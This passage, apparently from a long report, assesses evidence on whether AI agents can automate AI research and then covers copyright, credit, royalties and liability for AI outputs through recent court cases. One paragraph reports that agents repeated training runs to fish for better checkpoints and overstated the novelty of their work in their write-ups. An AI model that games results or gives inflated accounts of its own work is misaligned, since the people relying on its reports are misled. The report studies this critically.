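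| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Had not seen it | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had not seen it | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Remembered it from training | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still short of it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Remembered it from training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5, given the paper | Had the full text | Still short of SDPO |

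Knowing the answer can only help a model, so a high score from one that has seen the paper is weak evidence of ability, but a low score is informative. The low scores here separate ideas from execution. If a model can't match the result with the paper in front of it, at least part of the first two models' shortfall must have come from running the experiments badly rather than from a lack of ideas.

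The agents' own write-ups would have misled anyone who relied on them. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

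The comparison is harsh in that SDPO is a published success, and most human projects with the same budget would presumably not have produced one either. The test also covers only one method, so a model that fails to find it might find another.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Unpublished questions, like those the mathematicians behind *First Proof* posted, avoid the problem of the cutoff. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data that no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading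 conference. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the results.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers' overall scores are clear rejections. Originality was the highest score for the first paper and tied for the highest for the second, so a lack of new material was not the main complaint. The experts noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents then went wrong.

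Both agents gave up too early. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration, including three different methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The tables agent tested its most ambitious ideas on small datasets, dropped each one when it failed, and wrote a paper reporting that nothing worked. Its reviewer objected that a few failed signals from inside the model don't show that no such signal would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

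An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over as many as fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could speed up progress, because developers could train models against its verdicts. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

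The engineering went much better than expected. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, although nine of eleven collaborators on the study had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. This agrees with what researchers told Owen in 2024, that engineering would be the easier half of the job to automate.

Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that had been right for each paper, both would have failed 49% of the time. The consistent pattern of failure is stronger evidence, especially since another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way.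 Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for doubting forecasts of rapid automation, helped lead the study, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models.

### Ideas and execution in economics papers

The largest comparison of whole papers comes from economics. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, analysed 912 papers that AI systems had written without help and 41 human papers from two leading journals. To compare the gap in ideas with the gap in execution, Li used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

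*d* = (human mean − AI mean)/standard deviation.

Human papers scored higher than AI papers by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random human paper would score higher than a random AI paper about 94% of the time on ideas and about 74% of the time on execution.

A language model condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea belonged in the top of four tiers. That probability averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite graded the execution of the full papers from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the averages were 4.38 for human papers and 3.84 for AI papers.

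The models behind the idea score had learned which ideas get into prestigious journals, so the score doesn't measure distance from earlier work. Every human paper came from one of those journals, but the AI papers had passed no such filter, so selection alone would have produced some of the gap in scores. Unpublished human drafts would make a fairer baseline.

Li attributes 71% of the total gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The 71% is 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), which treats the two *d* values as if they were on one scale. Noise in a measure increases its standard deviation and so lowers *d*. If the execution grades are noisier than the idea scores, the 29% is too low. In a separate tournament where a model compared whole papers, execution scores also predicted a paper's rank better than idea scores did (correlations of 0.40 and 0.22).

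The most direct sign of narrow ideas is the choice of method. Difference-in-differences was used in 74% of the AI papers and 24% of the human papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy and places that didn't. Part of the gap comes from the system that produced the AI papers, which searched for policy changes that suit the method. The AI papers matched the human ones on routine checks of whether a result holds up (*d* = 0.08) and fell furthest behind at explaining why an effect occurs (*d* = 1.43).

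### How forecasters treat research judgement

In these tests, agents were better at engineering than at deciding what to try and when to stop. Forecasters mostly call the second skill judgement or taste, and they disagree about how long models will lack it.

Those who expect rapid automation treat research taste as one more skill that is improving. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* cites an Anthropic measurement from real research sessions, in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50% of cases and a later model did so in 60%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also said that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

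Both figures are consistent with the failures Kirgis and colleagues saw. An agent can choose a good next experiment at every point and still spend six days on a line of work it should have dropped on the first day. Counting decisions also gives a choice between two settings the same weight as the choice of project, and the few decisions left to people may be the ones that matter most.

Much of the case for short timelines comes from extrapolation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already reached the twofold speed-up its safety policy treats as dramatic. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no clear bottlenecks,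 though he allows that some may appear.

Forecasts depend on how speed-ups compound. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. Later generations take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole series fits into 24 months. Now suppose each generation includes 3 months of work that AI can't speed up, while the rest still doubles in speed. The generations then take 12, 7.5 and 5.25 months, and none ever takes less than 3. Both cases involve a twofold speed-up, so a forecaster can't tell from that figure which one is true.

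Kapoor and Narayanan expect something closer to the second case. They point out that a bottleneck is hard to see until it starts to limit progress, as happened with the energy supply for data centres. With Rishi Bommasani, they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by the pace of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. They don't rule out recursive self-improvement, and want better evidence about it.

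METR's latest results also suggest that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer marks, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction is any good.

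Kapoor and Narayanan think that optimising measurable targets won't lead to explosive progress by itself, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether AI progress requires open-ended research. If it doesn't, their experiment provides little evidence about the pace of progress.

### Measurements that should move a forecast

The table gives the direction in which each kind of result should move the date by which someone expects AI to automate AI research.

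| Measurement | Should bring the date forward | Should push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to match a method published after their cutoff | They match its gain | Much stronger models still fall far short |
| Original authors grade agents' work on unpublished questions | They accept it | They keep rejecting it for poor judgement |
| Agents work repeatedly on the same problem | Later runs add to earlier gains | Later runs find the same gains again |
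| A model that has seen the answer tries to implement it | Little, since memory may explain success | It fails |
| Progress on checkable tasks | It speeds up, though this covers only part of the research | It slows despite more computing power and AI help |
| Blind ratings of untested proposals | Little, since ratings fell once researchers carried out the ideas | Little |
| Share of new n-grams, or distance in meaning | No change | No change |

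The table doesn't show how people do on the same tasks, which would help interpret most of its other measurements. Epoch AI compared its agents with one successful paper, Li compared AI papers with articles in top journals, and Kirgis and colleagues graded agents against the standard of a leading conference. Giving several researchers the same question, budget and six-day limit as the agents would show how often people fail. If most of their papers were also rejected, the agents' results would be much weaker evidence that automation will stall.

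## What the evidence implies for credit, payment and legal responsibility

One of the AI-written proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined matched a 2023 paper step by step but used different terms. A court would probably find no copyright infringement, because copyright protects how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself. A university could still call the proposal plagiarism. Neither finding would settle whether anyone owes the paper's authors money, or who would be responsible if the method did harm.

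Each of these questions needs its own evidence.

| Question | What someone has to show | Evidence that helps | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an output infringe copyright? | It reproduces protected expression from a work its maker had access to | Exact and near-exact matches, and proof that the work was in the corpus | Similar meaning, since facts and ideas are free |
| Does someone deserve academic credit? | The idea, method or wording appeared earlier | Experts looking for a precedent | A low share of matching n-grams |
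| How much should a work's owner receive? | How much the work contributed | Data attribution | Similarity alone |
| Who is liable for a harmful output? | Who could have foreseen or prevented it | Records of testing and safeguards | Novelty of any kind |

Access to the earlier work matters in copyright because two people who independently write the same sentence don't infringe each other's rights. A match is stronger evidence of copying when it is long, when the work was in the training corpus and when the passage isn't a stock phrase. Similarity in meaning is much weaker evidence. Davydov and colleagues advise against using their scores, which describe groups of outputs, to support claims about provenance or copyright.

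### Lawsuits that turned on similarity

The clearest ruling on memorised text comes from the Munich Regional Court, which on 11 November 2025 largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. GEMA had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it gave them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). European law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model itself.

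Similarity was decisive because the court used the outputs to infer what the model contained. According to a press release quoted by HODL FM, the court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. A match on a three-word chorus would have been much weaker evidence. Researchers reason the same way when they treat a shared run of 50 tokens as a copy.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists an appeal as pending. The court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I — 11 November 2025*, 2025).

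A week earlier the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images, a picture library, had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The court still had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The law firm CMS reports that the judge found a model can in principle be an article under the relevant law, but this one contained no infringing copies of Getty's works. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over old outputs that showed its watermarks.

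The Munich judges could compare outputs with nine sets of lyrics, whereas the London judge had no copyright claim about outputs to decide. A finding that Stable Diffusion holds no copies of Getty's works doesn't show that it holds no copies of any picture, since researchers have recovered near-identical training pictures from it. Getty also disputes the law, arguing that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The judge who gave it permission to appeal said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). The High Court recorded in its order that it had not ruled on the training claim, because Getty had withdrawn it (Mondaq).

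In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) examine whether a model is a copy, a question no American court had decided when they wrote. They expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. The article discloses that Lemley has represented defendants in several of the American cases.

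Under their test, whether a model's parameters are a copy of a book would depend on the book. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised nearly all of a few books and little of many others, so the same parameters could be a copy of one novel but not of another. The answer would also depend on how much effort counts as straightforward, since researchers who set out to extract text recover much more of it than ordinary users do. A developer could change the answer without changing the parameters, by adding a filter that blocks long matches.

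### Lawsuits about the training itself

In most American cases, the main question is whether a developer may copy works to train a model. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending suits about generative AI, most of them about training. The usual defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

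In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence for AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, so there were no outputs to compare. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the similarity evidence favoured Meta because an expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. But the judge stressed that Meta won partly because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He expected that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be unlawful.

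Anthropic still had to pay for how it obtained some of the books. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company settled for $1.5 billion after the judge found that it had stored over seven million pirated books. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 works, or about $3,100 each before legal fees. An author's payment doesn't depend on whether Claude can reproduce the book or learned anything from it.

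The September 2026 ruling against ROSS Intelligence used similarity in a less familiar way. ROSS had built a legal search engine that competed with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for it and based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The search engine only returned passages from court opinions, which aren't under copyright, so its outputs couldn't have infringed the headnotes.

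The trial judge compared the headnotes with the training material. A headnote and a memo question might resemble each other merely because both paraphrase the same judgment, so he looked for questions that closely resembled a headnote but differed markedly from the judgment behind it. He found that 2,243 of 2,830 candidates (79%) were so clearly copied that no reasonable juror could disagree. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he made the comparison himself because he was an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes. Studies of novelty rarely include a comparison with a possible shared source. An output that resembles one document could have come from another that both resemble, and checking that other document would often show this.

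On appeal, ROSS no longer disputed that it had copied Westlaw's headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI.

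Rightsholders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees it as a warning for chatbot developers. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that an expression loses protection when there are only a few ways to state the underlying idea. The same limit on wording affects measures of novelty. A correct summary of a legal rule or solution to a school mathematics problem can be worded in few ways, so a high similarity score for such text is weak evidence of copying.

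### Answers built from web pages

A chatbot that searches the web can copy an article that appeared after its training cutoff. The article is then in the prompt but not in the training corpus, so an output could be entirely new relative to the corpus and still be a copy.

The European Union's highest court is considering such a case. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's answers about its articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court to focus on the answers, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on those articles. He added a provisional view that European law generally permits training on protected works under the exception for text and data mining. This view is in tension with the Munich ruling that the exception did not cover training the model. His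 opinion doesn't bind the court, whose judges are still deliberating.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a publisher has no monopoly on the news itself, so a chatbot may report the facts in an article. But its answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original. The chatbot may also infringe if it reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.

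An n-gram search could find evidence of reused expression, but the test also depends on what readers would do, which no comparison of texts measures. Two answers with the same word overlap could affect readers differently if one gave the article's opening line and the other its conclusion. An embedding comparison would capture too much, because it would place a plain retelling of the facts close to the article even though the retelling is lawful.

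### Licences for generated code

Most public code comes with a licence. Some licences require anyone who reuses the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes their own modified program to license it on the same terms. A programmer who accepts a function that an assistant has reproduced from its training data may therefore take on these duties without knowing it, because the suggestion usually comes without the notice.

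Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in 2022. They relied partly on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright notices from works. The trial judge dismissed that claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but asked an appeal court whether the law requires identical copies.

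The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. According to the official summary of Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Copilot and Codex do not remove or alter the information on an existing copy, but create new works that never contained it. This reasoning doesn't depend on how close the copy is, so even a word-for-word recitation might not violate the provision. The summary leaves open whether copies must be identical in other cases under the same law. The court also declined to consider a theory about notices removed from the training data, because the programmers had forfeited it.

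Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the Doe v. GitHub ruling as a refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Anthropic cited the ruling the next day against a similar claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). But the ruling covers only copyright notices. The court counts code as new if the program generated it afresh, and such code can still match someone's file line for line. The file's owner could then sue for ordinary infringement or for breach of the licence.

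Renamed copies are difficult cases for licences because exact matching misses them, even though changing variable names wouldn't normally free a long, distinctive function from its licence. A company that relies on an exact-match filter can therefore still ship licensed code. A semantic clone, which does the same thing with different code, is much safer because copyright doesn't protect what a program does.

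Programmers have long relied on that principle for clean-room rebuilds, in which people who have never seen a program's source code write a new program from a description of its behaviour. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses a developer who reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven of Adobe's creative programs from public specifications and observation. It is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote. A clean room is harder to prove when a model is involved, because the developer can swear that he never saw the original code but, without access to the training corpus, can't swear that the code wasn't in it.

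An output that is new relative to the training data does not automatically belong to its user, and newly generated code may have no owner. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works generated purely by AI, and the Supreme Court let that position stand in March 2026, according to Mills.

### Paying by contribution

Payment requires an amount, which a ruling on infringement doesn't supply. Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed a way to calculate one in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024). They treat copyright owners as players in a cooperative game. The value of a group of owners is the log-probability that a model trained on that group's works would give to the output someone has paid for. Each owner's royalty share is then

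share*ᵢ* = *φᵢ* / Σ *φⱼ*,

where *φᵢ* is owner *i*'s Shapley value.

Suppose a picture draws on works by Ana and Ben. Ana's works alone raise its log-probability by 6, Ben's alone raise it by 2, and the two together raise it by 7. Ana's works add 6 if they are counted first and 5 if they are counted second, so her Shapley value is the average, 5.5. Ben's is 1.5, the average of 2 and 1. If the service sets aside 70 cents for the picture and divides it in proportion to these values, Ana gets 55 cents and Ben gets 15. Leave-one-out effects would be 5 for Ana and 1 for Ben, leaving 1 of the 7 unassigned.

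In experiments with artworks, Wang and colleagues found that the shares identified the most relevant sources. But their method needs a model for every combination of owners, so it could divide money only among a few large catalogues. The catalogues' managers would then need some other rule to divide it among thousands of artists.

Copies cause a worse problem. Suppose a third person, Cal, registers exact copies of Ana's pictures as his own. Once either set has been added, adding the other gains nothing, so the two split Ana's credit. Ana's payment falls from 55 cents to about 28, Cal also gets about 28, and Ben gets 13. The formula is working as intended, because it measures what each set of files contributed, not who made them. A royalty system therefore needs a registry of ownership and a search for duplicates before it calculates payments, though a close paraphrase or a redrawn picture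 could still get past the search.

Methods that avoid retraining are also too rough for paying individuals, because a high score may not predict how deleting a work from the training data would affect the model. Researchers can average out such errors over many examples, but that doesn't correct a wrong payment to one artist. Artists would also have to trust scores they can't check, because the developer holds the corpus and the model.

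### How payments work in practice

Most payments in 2026 do not depend on measuring influence. The Anthropic settlement pays per book. In June 2026 Getty signed a licence with OpenAI for the display of its pictures. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) contrasts this licence with Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI. A log of the pictures a service shows its users is enough to calculate payment for displaying them. In 2023 Adobe paid contributors to its stock library a bonus for the use of their pictures in training its image generator, based on how many pictures each person had supplied and how often customers had licensed them.

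The music industry has come closest to basing payment on attribution. In September 2025, the Swedish collecting society STIM introduced a licence that requires AI companies to use attribution software from Sureel to trace outputs to the songs they draw on. That autumn, Universal settled with Udio and Warner settled with Suno, and both record companies agreed to license their catalogues. The financial terms of such deals are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is paid according to attribution scores.

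An attribution score can be useful in a licence even if it doesn't accurately measure what caused an output. Collecting societies already divide some revenue using samples and surveys, and musicians accept the errors because they agreed to the rules in advance. A score used this way needs to be predictable and hard to manipulate. In court, however, the other side can challenge whether the score measures what it is supposed to.

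### Credit for ideas and discoveries

Academic rules are stricter about ideas than copyright law is. US federal rules on research misconduct count taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without credit as plagiarism. The person must have acted at least recklessly, so a researcher who unknowingly publishes a model's version of somebody else's method may not be guilty of misconduct. But she still has to cite the earlier paper once she learns about it.

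Journals mainly regulate who is responsible for a paper's content. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow AI tools to be authors and asks authors to disclose how they used them. It makes the human authors responsible for checking that nothing in the paper is plagiarised, including AI-generated text and images, and does not accept citing AI-generated material as a primary source. *Nature* also bars language models from authorship and asks authors to document any use other than copy-editing.

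Such a disclosure identifies the tool but not the sources of its ideas. In a typical statement, Davydov and colleagues report using language models for help with code, plots and wording, but not for ideas or experimental design. If a model had suggested the idea, disclosing that would not have shown readers which earlier papers deserved a citation. Somebody would still have to search for them, and Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest the search works better when an expert starts by presuming that a source exists. Whoever submits the work is best placed to do this, because the search is part of their responsibility and they can ask the model for related methods that go by other names.

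Mathematicians come closer to tracing sources with their public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which its maintainers correct when someone finds a precedent. A proof in Lean also records which library theorems each step uses, so it shows what the proof depends on far more precisely than a bibliography does. It doesn't show who first thought of combining those theorems, and the library may not name the people who proved them.

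Levent Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof separates his own ideas from Claude's, which include the long chain of theta lifts. This is more than a journal would require. Under the journals' rules Claude can't be an author, so nobody holds the credit for that step in the usual sense. Crediting Alpöge would misdescribe what happened, and crediting Anthropic would reward a company for an idea that none of its employees had. Describing who and what did each part avoids both problems and lets later readers correct the record.

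### Responsibility for harmful outputs

Novelty doesn't excuse a harmful output. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The statement was new, and it contradicted the airline's own web page. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

The same test can favour the developer. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. In both cases the outcome depended on what the company did to prevent the error and what the reader could reasonably believe.

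The Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for copied song lyrics because simple prompts had produced them and the company had chosen the training data and the model's architecture, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* also reports that simple prompts did not shift liability to the user. Someone who spends hours breaking a model's safeguards to extract a novel is in a different position. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible when the infringing use is inherent in the provider's business model, or when the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent that use.

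Measurements of copying matter for legal responsibility because they show what a developer could have known. Duplicated text is the most likely to reappear, so a developer can predict much of the risk by counting copies in the corpus before training. Easy precautions also help, such as instructing the model not to reproduce existing text. A company that had neither counted duplicates nor filtered them would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen its model reciting a song.

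### Whether influence alone creates a debt

Developers have a strong argument that they owe nothing when a model learns from a work without copying it. People learn from books, paintings and other people's code, then compete with those who made them, without paying royalties for the influence. A law that charged for influence would give authors control over ideas and styles, which copyright deliberately leaves free. American courts have so far agreed on the narrower point that training a model on a book does not make every output an infringement. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2024 ruling that rejected such a claim from authors whose books had been used for training.

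The evidence on attribution also seems to help developers, since removing one book from a corpus of trillions of tokens rarely changes what a model writes. If a service divided $100 million a year equally among three trillion tokens of training text, a novel of 100,000 tokens would earn $3.33 a year.

Even if removing any single novel from the corpus changed nothing, removing all of them would presumably make a model much worse at writing fiction. The analogy with a human reader is also imperfect, because a person who learns from a thousand novels can't then write a million. The judge in *Kadrey* took seriously the possibility that a flood of AI-written books could reduce demand for the originals without copying a sentence from them. Authors who argue for payment on these grounds are asking for a share of what their works made possible together, and don't need to prove that any one output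 came from any one book.

That argument supports pooled payment better than individual royalties. Many European countries already add a levy to the price of blank media and recording devices to compensate for private copying, and collecting societies share out the money without tracing each copy. A levy on AI services could work the same way. It would pay authors whose books sell well, or who join a society, and might pay little to the writer of an obscure manual that a model learned a great deal from. It would also require a political decision about how much is owed, because that amount cannot be derived from measurements of influence.

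Szpunar writes that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, an academic article about the same case, warns that a hasty decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy run by multinationals. In such an economy, publishers and owners of large catalogues could be paid while creators' consent and share of the revenue remained unresolved.
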